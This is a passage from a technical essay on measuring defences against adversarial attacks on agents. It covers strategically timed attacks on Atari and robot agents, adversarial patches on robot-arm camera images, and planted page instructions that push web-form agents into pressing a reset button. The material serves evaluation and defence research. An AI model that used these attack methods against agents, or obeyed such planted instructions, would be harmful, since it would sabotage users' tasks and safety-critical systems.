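4. If one sequence leads to a sufficiently different and dangerous state, the attacker carries it out. Otherwise, the attacker waits and repeats the calculation at the next step.

For a simulated racing car, the measure of danger was the car's distance from the centre of the road. In one run, no wrong action at step 36 would have moved the car far enough from the centre, so the attacker did not attack. At step 64, one wrong action would have put the car in danger by step 67, so the attacker attacked.

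One attack method succeeded by altering one step in the racing simulator and two in Pong and Breakout. A second method, which trains a network to decide when and how to attack without a hand-written measure of danger, needed fewer than five steps on four simulated robot tasks. Changing two actions in a 1,000-step episode still leaves top-1 agreement at 99.8%.

*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) shows agreement and reward side by side for three attacks on a Pong agent with the defence off. The agreement column follows from the paper's figures, since the action changes only when an attack takes place and succeeds.

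| Steps attacked | Attacks that changed the action | Top-1 agreement | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 100% | 44% | −9.38 |
| 15% | 100% | 85% | −8.69 |
| 4% | 98% | about 96% | −11.44 |

The agent earned almost the same reward under the first two attacks, although one changed nearly four times as many actions as the other. The third attack changed the fewest actions but reduced reward the most. With only three test runs per result, the differences in reward may be noise, but the differences in agreement are far too large to be noise.

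Li and colleagues report a clean reward of 17.91 for their Pong agent, so the first attack lowered its reward by about 27 points and the third by about 29. If the episodes were equally long, the average wrong action reduced the reward about 15 times as much under the third attack as under the first.

These agents had no defence, but the same reasoning applies to the mistakes that remain after a defence is used. Suppose an attacker alters every frame and a defence raises agreement to 96%. The agent may play almost perfectly if the mismatches in the other 4% of frames happen while the ball is far away, but it may lose as heavily as the agent in the last row if they happen as the ball reaches the paddle. The reversed-attack rate has the same weakness because it counts every successful attack equally.

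Mismatches that remain after a defence may also occur in critical states more often than they would by chance. An adaptive attacker has good reason to focus on those states, and a denoiser that blurs small objects does the most harm when the exact position of the ball matters.

### Low agreement and good reward

Agreement can also be low when reward is unchanged, even without a skilled attacker. In Breakout, FIRE and NOOP have the same effect once the ball is in play. Suppose the original policy chooses NOOP on 70% of steps, all with the ball in play, and the defended policy chooses FIRE on those steps but matches the original on the rest. Top-1 agreement is then 30%, although the reward is the same. The evaluator can prevent this by counting the two actions as one whenever the ball is in play.

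Merging actions is harder when they are equivalent only as part of a sequence. On a grid, moving right and then down leads to the same square as moving down and then right. An agent that reverses the order fails to match the original decision on the first step, but may match the decision the original agent would make from the square it has now reached. If the two routes are equally safe, neither action reduces the reward.

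Other defences choose a different action on purpose. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How tested their cautious rule on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 headings. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. The attacker shifts the pedestrian's observed position, so an ordinary DQN may steer through a space that only looks empty.

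The cautious agent often passes the pedestrian at a greater distance than the original policy would if it saw the true position. In runs of 500 episodes per setting, collisions under attack fell as the team raised the budget the rule assumes, and the reward rose as a result. The attacker chose alterations to fool an agent that takes its highest-scoring action, so an adaptive attack might have caused more collisions.

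With those rewards, an action that differs from the original can reduce the return only slightly. At γ = 0.99, a detour that delays the goal by three steps lowers the return by about 0.03, while a collision that ends the run lowers it by more than 1. An evaluator who counted only matching headings would penalise both equally.

### Is the original decision the right target?

A defence that can work out the true state should usually take the action the original policy would take there, but if it can't, guessing that action may be a bad idea. The following invented values are for a car that detects an obstacle ahead but cannot determine which side it is on.

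| | Obstacle on the left | Obstacle on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 0 | 10 |
| Steer right | 10 | 0 |
| Slow down | 8 | 8 |

With a clear view, the original policy steers away from the obstacle and never slows down. If both sides are equally likely, a defence that guesses a side matches the original policy half the time and earns 5 on average. A defence that slows down always earns 8 but never matches the original policy, so choosing actions to maximise agreement reduces the reward in this example.

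Zhang and colleagues constructed a small example in which the original policy fails completely under attack. There are three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on", which leads from the first state to the second, from the second to the third and from the third back to the first. The agent earns 1 for moving on from the first state, for staying in the second and for staying in the third. Everything else earns nothing. The attacker may show the agent any state in place of the true one. (The paper's printed list of transitions contradicts its own results, so this description follows the results.)

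The best policy without an attacker moves on from the first state and stays in the other two. With γ = 0.99, it earns a discounted return of 100 from any starting state. An attacker can make this policy choose the wrong action every time by showing it the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in the second or third. The attacker has no influence over a policy that chooses actions at random, because its choices don't depend on the state it is shown.

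| Policy | Start in first state | Start in second state | Start in third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Original, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, with or without attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay, with or without attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, with or without attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

Each wrong action in this example reduces the reward by exactly 1, so agreement and reward rise and fall together. Under attack, the random policy has 50% agreement and earns half the clean reward, while the original policy has 0% agreement and earns no reward. The ranking reverses on unaltered observations, where the original policy has 100% agreement by definition and the random policy has 50%. An evaluator who tested a retrained policy only for agreement on clean inputs would reject the one that does better under attack.

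If the agent could tell which state it was in, it would still earn the most by following the original decisions to move on from the first state and stay in the others. But the original rule of trusting the observation fails. Because each action has a fixed result, an agent that knew its starting state could do better by ignoring the observations and tracking its own moves. Defences that use recent history, such as the denoiser of Xiong and colleagues, rely on a weaker form of this idea.

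The example also shows that there may be no single best policy to use as a target instead. Always staying earns 100 from the second and third states but nothing from the first, while the random policy earns 50 from all of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that no policy based only on the current observation is at least as good as every other from every starting state. The better choice depends on where episodes begin and how much the user fears the worst case.

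### Weighting agreement by the cost of a mistake

An evaluator can bring agreement closer to reward by giving critical states more weight. One natural weight is the difference between the best and the worst action values:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a), \qquad A_w = \frac{\sum_t w(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}\left[a_t^{\text{defended}} = a_t^{\text{clean}}\right]}{\sum_t w(s_t)}$$

WocaR-RL, one of the training methods in Andam and colleagues' comparison, uses this difference as a state weight. It multiplies the stability penalty by the weight, so training more strongly penalises unstable actions in states where a bad action would lose a lot of reward. The preference function of Lin and colleagues has the same form, with probabilities in place of values, but the attacker uses it.

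If the best and worst actions differ by 0.01 on each of 99 easy steps and by 10 on one critical step, an agent that goes wrong only on the critical step has 99% top-1 agreement but 9% weighted agreement. An agent that gets only the critical step right has 1% top-1 agreement but 91% weighted agreement.

The state weight still treats every wrong action in the same state alike. If four actions have values of 10, 9.9, 2 and 0, choosing the second counts as badly as choosing the fourth. Dividing the total loss in Q-value from the defended actions by the total weight avoids this:

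$$A_c = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \left[Q(s_t, a_t^{\text{clean}}) - Q(s_t, a_t^{\text{defended}})\right]}{\sum_t w(s_t)}$$

This score is 1 if the agent always takes the original action and 0 if it always takes the worst action. In the four-action state, the second choice scores 0.99 and the fourth scores 0. Taking a different action of equal value does not lower the score.

Both scores are only as accurate as the values used to compute them. The lemma requires the reward that the original policy would collect, but a DQN's values estimate what the best possible play would collect. The two differ if the original policy is far from optimal. A DQN trained with every reward counted as 1 also values a seven-point brick no more than a one-point brick. Korkmaz's experiments suggest that the values of lower-ranked actions may be especially inaccurate after adversarial training.

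Errors in the estimated values can also add up to a false loss. The clean action is by definition the one with the highest estimated value, so its estimated advantage over any other action can't be negative. If two actions are equally good but the network rates one 0.1 higher, choosing the other always counts as a loss of 0.1. If this happened at each of 1,000 steps, an agent that did no harm would appear to have lost 100 points. The score also doesn't detect cases where the defended action was better than the original one.

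Small errors in value estimates can lead to a worse policy. Kakade and Langford cite a standard result for an agent that tries to improve an existing policy by choosing actions according to estimates of that policy's values. If the estimates are off by at most *d*, the new policy may earn up to 2γ*d*/(1 − γ) less reward than the old one, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that is 198*d*, so an error of 0.05 could reduce the reward by almost 10.

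If the network outputs only probabilities, or its values are unreliable, the evaluator can measure the cost directly in a simulator:

1. Save the state of the game whenever the defended action differs from the clean one.
2. Take the clean action, let the original policy play to the end with no attacker, and record the reward.
3. Return to the saved state, take the defended action, and again let the original policy finish.
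4. Repeat both with several random seeds and compare the averages.

This requires restarting from a chosen state, which most game emulators and physics simulators allow but a physical robot doesn't. Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many runs, so testing a random sample of the mismatches would keep the number of runs manageable.

There is also a theoretical reason to play the game instead of relying on recordings. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere, for example because a robot's sensors capture less than a human sees. Such a learner has to make some mistakes and must interact with the environment to find out which are particularly harmful. An agent with badly altered observations is in a similar position.

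If the evaluator measured the reward lost to each mismatch in this way, the losses would add up to the gap between clean reward and reward under attack, apart from random error. Playing whole episodes gives that gap with far less work, but the individual losses also show whether the agent lost its reward through hundreds of slightly worse moves or through two missed balls.

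## Whether the whole episode recovers

Suppose an attacker drives a Breakout agent's paddle to the left for half a second, and then a defence starts to work perfectly while the ball is falling on the far right. The defended agent now moves right, as the original policy would, and every later action also matches. But the paddle is too far away to reach the ball, and the agent loses a life. Top-1 agreement compares actions in the state the agent has reached, so the defence scores 100% from the time it starts working, however bad that state is.

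### Restarting from the state the attack left behind

An evaluator can measure the damage by stopping the attack partway through an episode and checking whether the agent can still finish its task:

1. Let the attack run for *k* steps, then save the complete state of the simulator.
2. Remove the attack, so that the agent receives unaltered observations again.
3. Let the same policy continue from the saved state, with only the steps that were left in the episode.
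4. Record whether it succeeds, and repeat for many episodes.
5. Do the same from states that the agent reached at the same step without the attack.

If *s*<sub>e,k</sub> is the state of episode *e* at that point and *H*<sub>e,k</sub> is the number of steps left, the recovery rate over *N* episodes is

$$\text{SR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\Pr\left(\text{success within } H_{e,k} \text{ steps} \mid s_{e,k},\ \text{no attack}\right)$$

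Removing the attack has the same effect on the agent as switching on a cleaning defence that never makes a mistake. The recovery rate is therefore the best result a defence can achieve by restoring the original decisions from step *k* onwards. A defence could do better only by acting differently from the original policy.

In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test without an attacker. They locked one joint of a simulated robot arm, released it after a set number of steps, and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the fewer tasks the policy completed. Any long disturbance might have this effect, so the result doesn't show whether errors caused by an attacker are worse than ordinary ones.

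### Errors of equal size, unequal damage

Wu, Guo and colleagues made that comparison in *Beyond Patch Removal* (September 2026). Their main policy, OpenVLA-OFT, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It plans movements in *action chunks* of eight, each of which takes 0.4 seconds to carry out. The tasks came from LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal, two sets of ten simulated tasks in which the arm handles objects.

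The attacker computes a patch in advance and pastes it over 5% of each camera image, so the budget limits the area of the change. With the patch in view for the whole episode, the success rate on LIBERO-Long fell from 91% to 9%. A patch of random pixels lowered it only to 80%.

To find out what remains after the patch is gone, the team compared five versions of each episode, all restarted at the same point with the same number of steps left:

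- In the attacked version, the policy had been seeing the patch.
- In the clean version, nothing had disturbed it.
- In the occlusion control, it had been seeing random pixels in the same place.
- In the error-matched control, it had seen the true picture, but the team had added a random error to its actions, in a new direction at each chunk.
- The fixed-direction control was the same, except that the error kept one random direction throughout the episode.

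The size of the added error came from the attack. At each chunk, the team measured how far the patch moved the planned action, averaged over its *D* numbers, and scaled a random direction *u* to the same average:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left|a_i^{\text{patch}} - a_i^{\text{clean}}\right|, \qquad \eta = \rho\,\frac{u}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_i |u_i|}$$

The random error η moved the numbers by the same average amount as the patch. The table shows how often the policy completed the task after the restart. The count of chunks starts when the patch first has a clear effect on the actions, which means that for two chunks in a row its effect is larger than 95% of those caused by random pixels.

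| Task set and time of restart | Attacked | Fixed direction | Error-matched | Occlusion | Clean | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, at onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 100% | 77 |
| Long, 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 100% | 75 |
| Long, 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 100% | 74 |
| Long, 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 100% | 69 |
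| Goal, at onset | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 93 |
| Goal, 5 chunks later | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100% | 89 |

After two seconds of attack on LIBERO-Long, 25 of 69 episodes were still recoverable, compared with 62 or 60 after control errors of the same size. The 95% interval for the gap between the attack and the fixed-direction control runs from 37.7 to 62.3 percentage points. Action errors of equal size can therefore do different amounts of damage, and a score based on the distance between two continuous actions can miss most of that difference. The error sizes were not perfectly matched, because the team equalised them before the simulator trimmed the actions to their permitted range.

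The number of episodes falls over time because an episode counts only if all five versions have a valid state at that point. This drop cannot explain the trend, because even if the attacked agent had recovered in all eight episodes that dropped out of LIBERO-Long, its rate after five chunks would be 43%, compared with 78% at onset.

It is still unknown why the attack's errors do so much harm. They point in a steady direction from one chunk to the next, but so do the errors in the fixed-direction control. No object left the work area, and every failed episode ended because it ran out of steps, so some of these tasks might have succeeded with more time. The patch may concentrate its error on the part of the movement that matters most at that moment, while a random direction spreads the error over all parts of the movement, but the experiment does not test this.

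Results like these depend on restoring the state exactly. Wu and colleagues found that the simulator's standard save left out the gripper's internal command, the picture the policy was about to receive, and variables that place fixtures in the scene. Omitting the fixture variables alone could change a pixel by 198 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference an evaluator could easily mistake for lasting damage from the attack. They also saved the missing parts, and used a saved state only if continuing from it reproduced the original run's actions, length and outcome.

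When the occlusion comparison was repeated on OpenVLA, an older policy that chooses its movements one piece at a time, the policy recovered in 3.0% of attacked episodes and 42.4% of those with random pixels after the equivalent of five chunks. However, the two policies share most of their network, and all the experiments used one family of patch attacks in simulation, with no test of a printed patch on a real robot.

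### What a late defence can still save

Wu and colleagues also trained a *recovery adapter*, a small set of extra weights for the policy, to restore the original decision. In states reached under attack, the adapted policy learned to choose, with the patch in view, the action that the original policy would choose without it. The team then tested the adapter on patches not used in training, switching it on either one or five chunks after onset.

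| Defence | Long, after 1 chunk | Long, after 5 chunks | Goal, after 1 chunk | Goal, after 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Training on changed colours and brightness | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

A delay of 1.6 seconds cut the adapter's successes by more than half. Ordinary adversarial training, which pasted patches onto expert demonstrations, did about as well, so training on the damaged states brought no measurable benefit. Each run had only 26 eligible episodes on LIBERO-Long and 28 on LIBERO-Goal, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

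The 20.5% is not comparable with the 36.2% in the previous experiment, because here the patch stays in view after the defence starts. The team also chose the starting time by hand. In use, a detector would have to trigger the defence, and its delay would affect the defence's score. Lowering the detector's threshold would shorten this delay but cause more false alarms.

### When the original policy is the wrong one to return to

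Robots also get into bad states through their own mistakes. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,000 such states and restarted several policies from each. UnifoLM completed 98.83% of the LIBERO tasks from the normal start but only 48.00% from the bad states. π<sub>0.5</sub> completed fewer from the normal start (94.17%) but more from the bad states (64.40%). Clean reward from the normal start is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy will recover once a defence has removed an attack.

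On a second set of tasks, policies recovered from 15–20% of the states their own mistakes had produced, while other policies recovered from 58–70% of the same states. Some of this gap comes from selection, since the benchmark took the states from episodes that the original policy had failed. The gap still suggests that handing control back to the original policy can lose an episode that another policy might have saved.

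Li and colleagues give each policy a full new allowance of steps after the restart, so lost time does not count as damage. It would count if the policy had only the remaining steps. Using the remaining steps is the right choice for a task with a deadline, but a new allowance better tests whether the policy can handle the state at all.

Recovery also depends on how much the policy has to repair. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), OpenVLA-OFT recovered 39.4% of the time on one large set of tasks when it only had to retry a failed action, 10.1% when it first had to put an object back in a usable state, and 0% when something else in the scene blocked the way. Policies also recovered less often when they planned more movements before taking in a new image. A defence on such a robot cannot affect the movements already under way until the policy takes in the next image.

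### What ARB4WM measures after an attack stops

*ARB4WM*, the benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, includes a test in which the attack covers only the first half of the episode. It uses the reward for the whole episode as a proxy for recovery, but that total includes the half under attack. Suppose an agent can earn up to 500 points in each half. One that earns 250 under attack and 500 afterwards has recovered completely, while one that earns 400 and then 350 does worse after the attack stops. Both score 750. Reporting the reward for the second half separately would distinguish them.

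The timing of an attack affects the published scores, which average reward over several budgets on a scale from 0 to 1. R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, averaged 0.52 over the five attacks when every frame was attacked. When half the frames were attacked, it averaged 0.71 if they were the first half of the episode, 0.74 if they were every other frame and 0.78 if they were the second half.

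The researchers attribute the difference between the two halves to the agent's memory, which carries early errors into later decisions. But the physical state also carries errors forward, and the test cannot separate the two effects without restored states or matched controls. An evaluator could separate them by restoring the damaged physical state twice, once with the agent's own memory and once with a memory rebuilt from unaltered pictures of the same events. The benchmark's "defence recovery" score does not help, because it is calculated from reward the agent earns while the attack continues.

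### Pairing a clean episode with an attacked one

An evaluator often cannot save and restore everything, for example when the agent depends on a remote server. The alternative is to run the same task with the same random seed twice, once clean and once under attack, and compare the outcomes. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, did this in October 2026 with agents that fill in web forms. Their attacker plants an instruction in a page, such as a notice telling the agent to press a reset button. One network simulates the pages and another judges whether the agent completed the task. These are the results for 9,449 pairs:

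| | Attacked episode succeeds | Attacked episode fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean episode succeeds | 48.9% | 29.1% |
| Clean episode fails | 5.5% | 16.6% |

The attack is meant to stop the agent, so the 5.5% that went from failure to success are mostly chance. The shared seed does not fix everything that varies on the servers running the models. Chance must also account for some of the 29.1% that went the other way. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* when clean and *q* under attack, and the two runs are otherwise independent, then

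$$\underbrace{p(1-q)}_{\text{success to failure}} - \underbrace{(1-p)\,q}_{\text{failure to success}} = p - q$$

The 23.6-point difference between the two rates is therefore a fair estimate of how much the attack lowered the success rate, while the 29.1% alone overstates it.

The same paper's results allow a rough estimate of the noise without an attacker. The untrained agent completed 95 of the 150 tasks with all three seeds and 22 with none. On each of the other 33 tasks, two of the three possible pairs of seeds disagree, which makes 14.7% of all clean pairs, or about 7% in each direction. For the fully trained agent the figure is 6%. Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the apparent damage would therefore have occurred without an attack, though runs with different seeds may vary more than runs with the same seed. The pairs don't show which episodes would have failed anyway.

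In 13.4% of the changes from success to failure, about 370 pairs, the agent took the same actions in both episodes except for its final message. In some of these pairs, the agent clicked the submit button, the simulated page showed a notice that the submission was blocked, and the agent passed this on to the user. These episodes would score almost perfectly on a count of matching actions. The judge's verdicts are also fallible. With no attacker, the untrained agent completed 74.89% of the tasks according to the judge, but only 25.56% in a real browser that checked the submitted form exactly, partly because the browser rejected badly formed actions that the simulation had accepted.

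Rerunning an identical setup gives a *noise floor*, the share of outcomes that change when nothing else does. Even a floor of zero can be misleading, because outcomes may still depend on irrelevant settings. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) tested agents that choose from a list of software tools, one of them malicious. Repeated runs were identical, but changing a technical setting that affects the order of the list altered up to 17% of an agent's outcomes. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall success rate of the attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points. Bounite and Iklassov credit a defence with an effect only if that effect is larger than such settings could produce.

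Overall success rates also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the variation remained when the models always picked their most probable next word. If a defence raises success by three points in a single run, the gain may therefore be due to chance.

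Noise is especially misleading when an evaluator counts the episodes a defence has rescued. Suppose an agent completes a task 80% of the time when clean and 30% of the time under attack. The evaluator runs each episode clean, then attacked without the defence, then attacked with it, and counts a rescue when the results are success, failure, success. A defence that does nothing will appear to rescue 30% of the episodes that the attack ruined, because a second attempt under attack succeeds 30% of the time. The evaluator can measure this baseline by running the attacked episode a second time without the defence, and only rescues above the baseline count in the defence's favour.
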